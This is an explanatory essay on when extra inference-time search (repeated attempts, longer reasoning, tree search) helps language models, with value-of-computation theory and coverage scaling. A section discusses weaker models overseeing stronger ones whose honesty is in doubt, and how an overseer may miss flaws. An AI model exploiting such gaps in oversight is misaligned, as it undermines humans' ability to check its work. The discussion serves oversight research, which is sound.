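# When extra search at inference helps an AI model, and what that means for oversight by weaker models

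## Extra search at inference and the question it raises

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting how a given text should continue. Its developer first trains it once, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions and answers are good. The computation this takes is called training compute. Each question people then ask the finished model takes more computation, called inference compute or, in many papers, test-time compute.

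For years, most investment went into training. Larger models, longer training runs and bigger datasets brought steady gains, while users and developers often allowed a model only one attempt at each problem, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues observed in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). OpenAI announced o1 that year, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A chart from the announcement, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), shows o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising both with more training and with more computation spent on each problem when the trained model is used.

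Extra compute at inference helps some models a great deal on some problems, and hardly helps in other cases. This matters to anyone paying for the compute. It also matters for AI safety, because several proposals for controlling powerful models rely on giving a weaker model extra compute to check a stronger one.

### Tokens and budgets

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It reads all the tokens of a question in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, plus some further operations to relate the token to the earlier text. A model that uses all of its 10 billion weights therefore needs at least 20 billion operations per token,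 or at least 20 trillion for a 1,000-token answer.

Inference compute grows with the length of the work and the size of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, uses the usual measure, which is the number of tokens a model generates or reasoning paths it explores. Token counts are a fair way to compare runs of the same model, but they can mislead when comparing different models, since a model with 70 billion weights does roughly nine times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion. The smaller model could make several attempts with the computation the larger one uses for a single attempt.

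Token budgets vary so widely that researchers count them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A short reply may use a few hundred tokens. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, can use tens of millions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model it tested could complete a particular simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

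Heavy use of this kind has become ordinary. By May 2026 Google was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second by its own count, and Epoch AI estimated that Google's volume was growing about tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share the year before. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their spending on coding agents about every month, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

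### Three forms of search

Much of that volume is plain question answering. This section is about the part devoted to search, meaning any use of extra inference compute to find a better answer than the model's first one. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by where the extra computation goes.

Extra search can take the form of independent attempts. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem many times from the start and take a different route each time. For example, a model can write 250 separate fixes for one software bug, and running the project's tests then identifies one that works.

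Extra search at inference can take the form of longer reasoning, where the model keeps extending and revising one line of work. For example, a model solving an equation substitutes its result into the original, finds that the two sides differ, and goes back to locate the error. Because it has no other attempt to fall back on, a model that misreads the problem at the start has to detect the mistake itself.

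Extra computation can also go into tree search, where the model compares unfinished solutions and continues only the promising ones. For example, a model looking for a proof might draft five possible first steps, score them, and develop the two that score highest. This can avoid a lot of wasted computation. But if the scoring discards every first step that leads to a correct proof, the model won't find one by searching further from the steps it kept.

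Real systems mix the three, and the best mixture depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied up to 12 advanced models on seven sets of test problems, most with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Spreading a fixed budget over parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model acts in a persistent environment, such as a code repository, and each step builds on the last.

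### Producing candidates and choosing among them

A search must produce a correct attempt and then select it. Brown and colleagues measured the first step by coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct. In the second step, a verifier selects among the attempts. The verifier can be a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests, a vote among the answers, a trained scorer or another model.

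A model can generate correct answers but fail to select them, or select well among answers that are mostly wrong. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The researchers then used majority votes and trained scorers to choose one answer per problem without consulting the answer key. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. This bottleneck in selection motivates work on better verifiers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) names it as one of two limits on parallel attempts, along with the delay from generating so many full solutions.

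Extra thinking doesn't help a model produce a correct answer when it lacks information it can't work out by reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tests one model on questions about obscure facts. With a search tool, more inference compute raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its rate of invented answers. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and the model invented answers more often.

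Choosing is harder to see in longer reasoning, because the model does it silently each time it keeps or drops an idea. To isolate this step, McFadyen and colleagues compared two conditions. In both, the model could submit answer after answer, but in one it was told only that each had been saved, and in the other it was told whether each was right. The feedback made the most difference on real software engineering tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines. AISI offers a similar explanation for the one clear case where it found that extra compute did nothing. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI notes that extra compute helps little where a model gets weak feedback or none.

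### The same budget, different returns

The puzzle is clearest when several models get the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave a range of models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and used test cases to check whether the programs were correct. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with a single attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, an increase of more than 300 times. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the largest Pythia model has six times as many weights as Gemma-2B. Extra attempts do help Pythia models on mathematics problems, where one of the smallest, with 160 million weights, went from solving 0.27% to 57%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models saw too little code in training.

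Other models have almost nothing left to gain from extra search. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct made repeated attempts at grade-school word problems, at least one attempt matched the answer key on every problem but one, and the key was wrong for that problem.

How much extra attempts help depends on a model's base success rate, the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. If three models have base success rates of zero, 1% and 95% on some problem, and each makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer stays at zero for the first, rises from 1% to about 63% for the second, and rises from 95% to practically 100% for the third. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the same three regimes in general terms and adds that one model can be in different regimes on different tasks.

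This helps reconcile two findings that look contradictory. AISI found that newer, stronger models gain more from a bigger budget than older ones do. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports that the smallest models gain most. Both can be true if the tests differ in difficulty. The newest models may be the only ones with a real but modest chance of success on AISI's hard cyber tasks, while on easier picture-and-text problems the large models already do well and the small ones have room to improve. This explanation is plausible, but neither source tests it.

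Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, traces a general account of when thinking is worthwhile to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 valued a computation by its effect on later decisions. A step of thinking is worthwhile only if it can improve the answer. For example, a minute spent checking traffic can save a driver half an hour if there are two roads home and either might be jammed, but checking doesn't help if there is only one road. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more computation.

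In these terms, another attempt by the hopeless model has no value because it will also be wrong, and another attempt by the strong model has little because its first answer is probably right. The same reasoning applies to choosing among candidates. If a verifier cannot tell a correct candidate from the wrong ones, generating a correct one does not help. Extra candidates can even make results worse, because a larger set contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which choosing the top-scoring candidate gave worse results as the number of candidates grew.

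In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size cost twice as much as the one before. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average. That may be cheap for a valuable task even if the chance of success is low, but spending on a routine task should stop much earlier.

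The theory does not predict which regime a model is in on a particular problem. Someone has to measure or estimate that, which also takes computation.

### Why this matters for oversight

An overseer is the person or weaker model that judges a stronger model's work. As models take on longer and more specialised tasks, people find it harder to tell good work from work that only looks good. A second model could help them, but the strongest model available may be the one whose honesty is in doubt. Several proposals therefore use a weaker model that its developers have better reason to trust, and make up for its weakness with amplification. This means giving the model more computation, copies of itself or helpers, without retraining it.

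Amplification has worked in the game of Go. As Forethought explains, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that quickly guesses good moves with a tree search that ran the network thousands of times before each move. The combination played better than the network alone but used much more computation per move. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the combination, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. In 2017, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, independently came up with the same cycle as an approach to making AI safe.

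Go is a favourable case, though. The rules determine who has won, so the verifier is perfect, and even a poor network sometimes picks a good move. An overseer reading a long report or a large program from a stronger model may have neither advantage. If it has no chance of seeing the flaw on any single reading, then, like the Pythia models, it will not be helped by a thousand attempts. If one reading in a hundred finds the flaw, someone still has to distinguish that correct objection from the ninety-nine mistaken ones.

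The stronger model can use extra inference compute too. AISI found that the gap between newer and older models on its cyber tasks widened as it raised the token budget for both. The best models could reliably do work that takes a skilled person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Raising both budgets equally could therefore leave a weaker overseer further behind. However, AISI measured how well models carry out tasks, and an overseer has the possibly easier job of judging finished work.

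## How to put a value on a computation

A company can work out what a market survey is worth before ordering it. It considers what it would do without the survey, what it would do after each possible result, and how much better it would do on average with the results. The decision theorist Ronald Howard formalized this calculation in 1966. In his theory, information has value only if it might change a decision.

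Two years later, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson applied Howard's idea about information to choosing among calculations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. A calculation can reduce uncertainty even though it brings in no new facts about the world. Someone who knows all the rules of chess still doesn't know which move is best, and looking further ahead makes them less uncertain, much as a survey makes a company less uncertain about its customers.

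*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) split the value of running a program into the benefit to the decision and the losses from running it, including those caused by waiting. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied this to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest, but if they aren't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of lung failure is above a certain threshold.

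The program calculates that probability from a network of 37 medical variables. It starts with a wide range and roughly halves it every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Once the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, more computing cannot change the advice and only makes the patient wait. Horvitz and colleagues found that the method could provide much of the value of a complete calculation well before the calculation finished.

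Russell and Wefald brought the idea to game-playing programs in the late 1980s. Their *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* treats each search step as a decision and values it as if it were the last step before the move. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes an Othello program that uses this method. The program repeatedly takes the search step with the highest net value, which is the step's value minus a deduction for the time it takes, and makes its move when no step has a positive net value. It also skips any position that couldn't change which move looks best. Against a standard program searching six moves deep, it won six of eight games while examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time spent choosing positions, though a sixtyfold difference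 leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

### Compute or stop

Hay and colleagues gave the theory its modern form, which treats thinking as a series of decisions. A reasoner, which can be a person or a program, has several options and doesn't know exactly what each is worth. At each point it can compute or stop. Each computation takes a fixed amount off the reasoner's final score and returns a result that changes its estimates. When the reasoner stops, it takes the option with the highest estimate, and its score is what that option is worth minus the deductions for computing. Choosing which computations to do and when to stop is called metareasoning.

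Choosing what to simulate differs from choosing among slot machines, a gambler's problem whose mathematics many search programs borrow. The gambler wins or loses money on every pull, whereas a reasoner that simulates a terrible option loses only computing time, because only its final choice counts. Hay and colleagues point out that programs using the gambler's rules therefore explore unpromising options too little, and that these rules provide no way to decide when to stop. A language model's attempts are like simulations in this respect, since a wrong draft does no harm unless someone submits it.

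Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, defines the value of a computation in terms of reduced losses. The same definitions are easier to follow as gains. Let h be the results so far, and U(h) the estimated worth of the best option given those results. A computation c has cost k and will return some result y, which the reasoner doesn't know yet. E[…] means the average over the possible results, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. The value of the computation if it were the last one before deciding is then:

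Myopic VOC of c = E[U(h, y)] − U(h)

Subtracting k gives the net myopic VOC. The full version also counts what the reasoner might do afterwards. Let V(h) be the best score the reasoner can expect from here on, not counting what it has already spent. It either stops and gets U(h), or pays for the most promising computation and continues:

V(h) = the larger of U(h) and the highest E[V(h, y)] − k over all available computations

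Full net VOC of c = E[V(h, y)] − k − U(h)

The reasoner should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive full net VOC. In small problems, a program can calculate V by working backwards from the points where the reasoner must stop.

Before costs, the myopic VOC is never negative. Tuisov proves this by noting that the reasoner can ignore the computation's result and take the option it would have taken anyway. It changes its choice only when the result makes another option look better, so on average it does at least as well as before.

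### Example: simulating an uncertain option

Hay and colleagues describe a choice between two options that is simple enough to work by hand. The first option is worth 0.5 for certain. The second is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its average value is also 0.5, so a reasoner that doesn't compute expects 0.5 from either option.

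Suppose the reasoner can simulate the uncertain option once before choosing. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, so the reasoner takes the uncertain option. A failure lowers it to 1/3, so the reasoner takes the safe option, which is worth 1/2. Each result has a probability of one half, so the expected value of the choice is now ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12. The myopic VOC of the trial is 7/12 − 1/2 = 1/12, or about 0.083. If running the trial lowers the payoff by 0.01, it is well worth running.

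Suppose the reasoner could learn the exact success rate. Half the time the rate would be below 0.5, and the reasoner would take the safe option, worth 0.5. The other half of the time the rate would average 0.75. The expected worth would be 0.625, up from 0.5 without the information. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.125, and no number of trials can be worth more than that.

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The bound holds because the optimal policy must do at least as well as stopping immediately, so its expected total cost can't exceed its expected gain, which is at most the value of perfect information. Here the bound is 0.125/0.01, or 12.5 trials on average.

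That limit applies to the average, and a single run can be longer. In some problems, a run has no fixed maximum length. For example, suppose the reasoner knows that the uncertain option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. Only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters, and if each trial takes little enough compute, the reasoner should continue while that difference is small. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so very long runs are possible, though their probability falls exponentially with length.

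### Why the myopic rule stops too early

The simplest way to apply the theory is to compute only while some computation has a positive net myopic VOC. In the example with an unknown rate from 0 to 1, this rule stops after a single trial, however few resources each trial uses. If the first trial succeeds, the estimate is 2/3. If a second trial then fails, the estimate drops to 1/2, which only ties with the safe option. If the second trial succeeds, the reasoner keeps the option it already prefers. Neither result improves the choice, so the myopic VOC is zero. The same is true if the first trial fails.

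However, two more trials could improve the choice, because if both fail, the estimate drops to 2/5 and the reasoner should switch to the safe option. A sensible plan is to run a second trial, and a third only if the second contradicts the first. The chance of a contradiction is one in three, so the plan costs 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.013 on average. After a contradiction the two options are tied again, and one more trial is worth 0.05. The plan's expected gain is therefore 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017, which is more than its average cost.

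Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never computes when the optimal policy would stop, because computing once and then stopping is one of the plans the optimal policy can choose. The myopic rule can still stop too early, since it often takes several results to change a decision.

This can hurt performance. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) compared policies on problems like the one above, with two to five uncertain options and a limit of 25 steps. Averaged over a wide range of computation costs, the optimal policy scored 0.6596 net of costs and the myopic rule scored 0.60. A policy that always computed as much as it could scored only 0.20, so in these problems thinking too long lowered the score much more than stopping too early did.

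The myopic rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. More generally, Callaway and colleagues note that the full value of a computation, before subtracting any penalty for computing, lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. Its position between them depends on the size of the penalty. In a test where a program had to predict one of two outcomes, the myopic value alone predicted the full value when the penalty was large, because the next step was likely to be the last. When the penalty was small, the value of perfect information mattered more.

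The myopic rule also gives an upper limit on how long the optimal policy continues. If the myopic rule would stop now and at every point the reasoner could reach by continuing, the optimal policy stops now. In the example, one more trial after n trials is worth at most 0.25/(n + 3), which falls to 0.01, the cost of a trial, when n reaches 22. From then on the myopic rule stops whatever the results have been, so the optimal policy never runs more than 22 trials. Halving the cost of a trial raises the limit to 47.

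### Example: checking an answer

Checking an answer is closer to what a language model does with extra compute. Suppose a reasoner has two candidate answers, A and B, and A is right with probability 0.6. It can run a check that points to the right answer with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. Without the check, it picks A and is right 60% of the time.

If the check points to A, the reasoner keeps A. If it points to B, the reasoner should switch only if B has become the more likely answer. The probability that B is right and the check points to it is 0.4 × q, and the probability that A is right and the check points to B anyway is 0.6 × (1 − q). The first is larger only if q is above 0.6. The reasoner then follows the check every time and is right with probability q rather than 0.6. The myopic VOC of the check is therefore max(0, q − 0.6), so a check with 80% accuracy is worth 0.2 and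 one with 60% accuracy is worth nothing.

Two independent checks, each with 60% accuracy, are worth something together, though. If the first points to B, it cancels the initial preference for A, and the two answers become equally likely. A second check would then raise the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. The first check points to B with probability 0.48, so the pair is worth 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048. If the reasoner can run at most two checks, this is also the full VOC of the first check before costs, even though its myopic VOC is zero.

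The reasoner needs the second check only when the first disagrees with its initial choice, so it runs 1.48 checks on average. The plan is worthwhile if the penalty per check is less than about 0.032. If the reasoner had to commit to both checks in advance, the penalty per check would have to be less than 0.024.

This depends on the checks being independent. If the second check always agrees with the first, it adds nothing, and the pair is worth zero. If it copies the first check half of the time and is independent otherwise, the pair is worth 0.024, half as much as two independent checks.

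| Checks run | Chance the final answer is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0 |
| One, 60% accurate | 0.600 | 0 |
| Two, 60% accurate, always agreeing | 0.600 | 0 |
| Two, 60% accurate, independent | 0.648 | 0.048 |
| Three, 60% accurate, independent | 0.648 | 0.048 |
| Four, 60% accurate, independent | 0.683 | 0.083 |
| One, 80% accurate | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The gains in the table come in steps rather than diminishing smoothly. A third independent check adds nothing to two, but a fourth does. A developer who tried one extra check, saw no improvement and concluded that checking was useless would make the myopic rule's mistake. The gains also depend heavily on accuracy. A single check with 80% accuracy is worth more than twice as much as four with 60% accuracy.

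### Information is not the same as value

A computation can reduce uncertainty on average and still have a myopic value of zero. For example, the check with 60% accuracy moves the probability of A from 60% to either 69% or 50%, but on its own it never gives the reasoner a reason to prefer B. Choosing the computation that reduces uncertainty the most can therefore favor one that doesn't improve the decision, although the reduction, which information theory measures in bits, is often easier to estimate than the effect on a decision.

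Tuisov proves that ranking computations by information can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses a reasoner that has to guess two unrelated facts and has time to look up only one. For example, suppose the first fact is the result of a fair coin toss, and the penalty for guessing it wrong is 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and the penalty for guessing it wrong is 1.

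Looking up the coin toss yields one bit of information, while looking up the other fact yields about 0.47 bits. But learning how the coin landed reduces the expected penalty by only 0.005, because a guess would be wrong half the time, with a penalty of 0.01. Looking up the other fact reduces the expected penalty by 0.1, because the reasoner would otherwise guess "false" and be wrong a tenth of the time, with a penalty of 1. Choosing the computation that yields more information therefore means choosing the one worth a twentieth as much.

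Information and value coincide when the task is to state probabilities and the score is logarithmic, a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For other tasks, information gives only an upper limit on value, so a very informative result may still be useless. Tuisov shows that if the loss has a maximum, a computation that yields little information must also have a low myopic value.

The same thing can happen in long reasoning. A model could spend thousands of tokens settling a detail that makes no difference to its final answer. Its uncertainty would fall steadily, but the extra compute would have no value.

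### Values inside a search tree

Valuing computations is more complicated in tree search, because some are valuable mainly for what they lead to. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms of boxes. (MCTS, or Monte Carlo tree search, estimates the worth of a move by simulating how play might continue.) One room has two boxes and the other has five, each holding an unknown amount of money. A person chooses a room, then opens one box and keeps what is inside.

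The rooms are equally good if the person has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if they can look inside the boxes after entering, because the best of five boxes is likely to hold more than the best of two. For example, if each box is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100, a blind pick is worth $50 on average in either room. If the person can look first, the room with two boxes is worth about $67 on average and the room with five about $83.

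The blind figure corresponds to what Sezener and Dayan call the static value of a move, which assumes that the reasoner will learn nothing more before making its later choices. The other figure is the dynamic value, which assumes that the reasoner will first resolve all the remaining uncertainty. A real search falls between these two cases, and Sezener and Dayan prove that the expected value of a move after any fixed plan of further computations lies between the static and dynamic values.

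How we define a computation's value affects when a search stops. A computation can improve later moves as well as the first, but older definitions gave it value only if it might change the choice of first move. Sezener and Dayan show that a search using static values and the older definition can stop before it finds the best move, even with unlimited computation. With their definition, which also counts improvements to later moves, the search always finds the best move eventually.

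In tests on peg solitaire, a puzzle in which the player removes pegs from a board, the static value did best when the budget was small. With larger budgets, the dynamic value matched the strongest alternative and beat the others. The theory would suggest this, since extra options add little value when the search will end before it can explore them. For a language model, an unfinished proof with many possible next steps can be worth more than one with a slightly higher score but only one next step, as long as enough budget remains to explore those steps.

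### What determines the value for a given model

The example of checking an answer extends to any starting confidence. If a reasoner choosing between two answers believes its preferred one is right with probability p, a single check with accuracy q is worth max(0, q − p). A check with 90% accuracy adds 0.3 when the reasoner is 60% sure and nothing when it is 95% sure. This is why the strongest models gain little from extra search on easy problems.

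Where there is room for improvement, the value of a computation depends on how reliable its result is. If the verifier is perfect and no attempt has been correct so far, one more attempt is worth the base success rate multiplied by the value of a correct answer. For the Pythia models on competitive programming, that product was zero or close to it. If the verifier is imperfect, as it was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, an attempt is worth less because the verifier may fail to select a correct answer.

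Independence matters more for language models than the simple examples suggest, because attempts by the same model share its weights, training data and often its misunderstandings. If a model misreads a question in one attempt, it is more likely to misread it in the next, so a vote among a hundred attempts may provide little more evidence than a vote among five. A model that reviews its own work may also overlook an error for the same reason it made the error, so a different model with the same accuracy could be a more valuable checker.

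Finally, whether a run is worth its cost depends on the value of a solution. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth making only if a solution is worth more than $1,000, even when a program can recognise a success.

The base success rate is usually unknown, so a reasoner can also learn about it from failures. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, ten failures in a row bring the estimate down to 1/12, and 98 bring it down to 1%. A reasoner that updates its estimate this way will eventually give up on a hopeless problem, but only after many failed attempts.

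### Where the assumptions can fail

The VOC formulas average over a computation's possible results, weighting each by how likely the reasoner thinks it is. They give the real value only if those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that results the reasoner considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Tuisov acknowledges that a reasoner with a wrong model of its own computations can rank them badly.

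Miscalibration can also make a computation harmful. Suppose a model is 60% sure of answer A over answer B and thinks a check has 90% accuracy, when its real accuracy is 55%. The model expects the check to raise its chance of being right from 60% to 90%, so it follows the check every time and is right only 55% of the time. Mistaking copies for independent evidence can cause the same loss. If three checks have 55% accuracy and always agree, a model that treats them as independent will switch to B whenever they favor it, and will again be right only 55% of the time.

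Overconfidence causes the opposite mistake. A model that estimates a 95% chance of being right, when the true figure is 60%, will assign no value to a check with 90% accuracy, even though the check would raise its accuracy from 60% to 90%.

The proof that myopic VOC is never negative also assumes that the reasoner can ignore a result. A program comparing numbers can do this easily, but a language model reasoning in one long text may not be able to. A mistaken line of thought stays in the text and can influence the final answer even after the model has rejected it. This may be one reason more search sometimes lowers accuracy.

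A developer could restore some of this freedom by saving the model's first answer and returning to it if further reasoning doesn't help. But something then has to judge whether the new answer is better, and that judgement can be wrong too. Similarly, a system that always submits the highest-scoring candidate can't ignore the scorer, even when it is unreliable.

The theory also assumes that computations affect only the final decision. Tuisov explicitly excludes cases where an intermediate step changes the outside world, but many agents take such steps. An agent that deletes a file while exploring a possible fix can't undo the deletion by ignoring what it learned. Working on a disposable copy of the project would make its steps more like simulations, but wouldn't let it take back an email it had sent.

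Even when all the assumptions hold, calculating the exact full VOC is usually impractical. It has to consider every possible result and every computation that might follow, which Tuisov notes is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. The calculation also takes computation itself, and Sezener and Dayan warn that their rules may be worth using only when each simulation requires a lot of it. Horvitz and colleagues suggested doing much of this work in advance, by recording how a method performs on many typical problems and using those records to decide when to stop. Developers can do something similar with language models by measuring how accuracy changes with budget on past problems, or by training a model with a reward based on VOC.

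## Repeated attempts and whether a model ever reaches the answer

The simplest search to analyse is a batch of independent attempts followed by a perfect check. The chance of finding a correct answer then depends only on the number of attempts and the success rate of a single attempt, p. A formal proof checker comes close to a perfect check, since it never accepts a wrong proof.

### The coverage formula

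One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

Coverage after N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a set of problems, coverage is the average of this figure over the set. The nth attempt adds something only if the first n − 1 attempts fail and the nth succeeds. If a solved problem is worth 1, then:

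Value of the nth attempt = p(1 − p)^(n − 1)

This is the nth attempt's value before the search begins. Once n − 1 attempts have failed, the next has probability p of succeeding, the same as the first.

A model's attempts at a question can be treated as independent even though they share its misunderstandings. Each attempt starts afresh with its own random choices, so one failure doesn't cause the next. The shared misunderstandings lower p, the base success rate, which is close to zero on a question the model nearly always misreads.

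| Base success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Gain from 1 to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 0.045 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.000 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Middling models gain the most from repeated attempts, but which models count as middling depends on the number of attempts. The gain peaks at a base success rate of about 4.5% with 100 attempts and about 0.09% with 10,000. The nth attempt helps a model most when its base success rate is 1/n.

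### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Much of the later research on repeated attempts builds on the 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues. They tested models on grade-school math, harder math (the MATH benchmark), competitive programming (CodeContests), formal proofs, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues that users reported in software projects. Each attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue was a session of exploring and editing code, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts instead of 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt. On all five sets, weaker models with enough attempts beat the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, then a leading model.

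Measuring coverage takes care because nobody can observe p directly. Suppose p is 1% and a researcher makes 100 attempts. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate of coverage at 100 attempts that averages about 0.47, but the true coverage is 0.63. The error comes mostly from sets of 100 attempts with no successes, which give an estimate of zero. Brown and colleagues used a formula that avoids this bias. They take n recorded attempts, c of them correct, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k of these attempts that contain at least one correct attempt.

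The average success rates hide large differences between problems. Gemma-2B succeeded on an average of 0.02% of its attempts at CodeContests problems. If its chance had been the same on every problem, the coverage formula implies that 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them, but they solved only 7.1%. By the same calculation, Pythia-160M's average of 0.27% on MATH would have taken it to practically 100%, but it reached 57%. A few problems account for most of the successes, and on many others the model's chance is far below the average.

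The eight Pythia models that solved no CodeContests problem may have a success rate per attempt that is zero or just very small. Ten thousand failures on a problem rule out a rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out one in a million. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually write a correct answer to anything. It is therefore only useful to ask whether a model can reach an answer within a given number of attempts.

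### Why coverage rises slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used Brown and colleagues' records of the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems to explain the slow rise. On any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, the chance that one attempt fails. Averaged over all the problems, however, the failure rate declines much more slowly once it is low, following a power law in which each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies it by about the same factor.

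The difference comes from how the base success rates are distributed. Suppose they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The smaller α is, the more problems have rates near zero. Write B(α, β) for the total area under that curve before scaling. The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all the problems:

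F(k) = (1/B(α, β)) × ∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of 1 − p from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is again the area under a beta curve:

F(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For large k this approaches a constant multiplied by k^(−α), which is a power law with exponent α.

If α and β are both 1, every base success rate is equally likely and F(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 1 problem in 11 unsolved, and 100 attempts leave 1 in 101. If every problem instead had a base success rate of one half, ten attempts would leave fewer than 1 in 1,000. With an α of 0.3, which is within the range of exponents Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts.

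After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k, and most of those left have rates around 1/k or lower. How fast the unsolved share shrinks depends on how many problems have rates near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, for a class of distributions much wider than the beta, that under mild conditions this share follows a power law in k with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero.

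This also affects how likely another attempt is to succeed when p is unknown. Under the beta distribution, problems still unsolved after k attempts have an average base success rate of α/(α + β + k). With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the average starts at 23% and falls to 0.3% after 100 failures. It falls because the easier problems tend to be solved first, while each problem's own success rate stays the same.

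A fitted power law can't show whether the remaining problems are solvable. The beta distribution assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it predicts that coverage will eventually approach 100%. If a tenth of the problems were impossible for the model, coverage would level off at 90%, and a curve fitted to only a few attempts per problem might not show this.

### A weak model chasing a strong one

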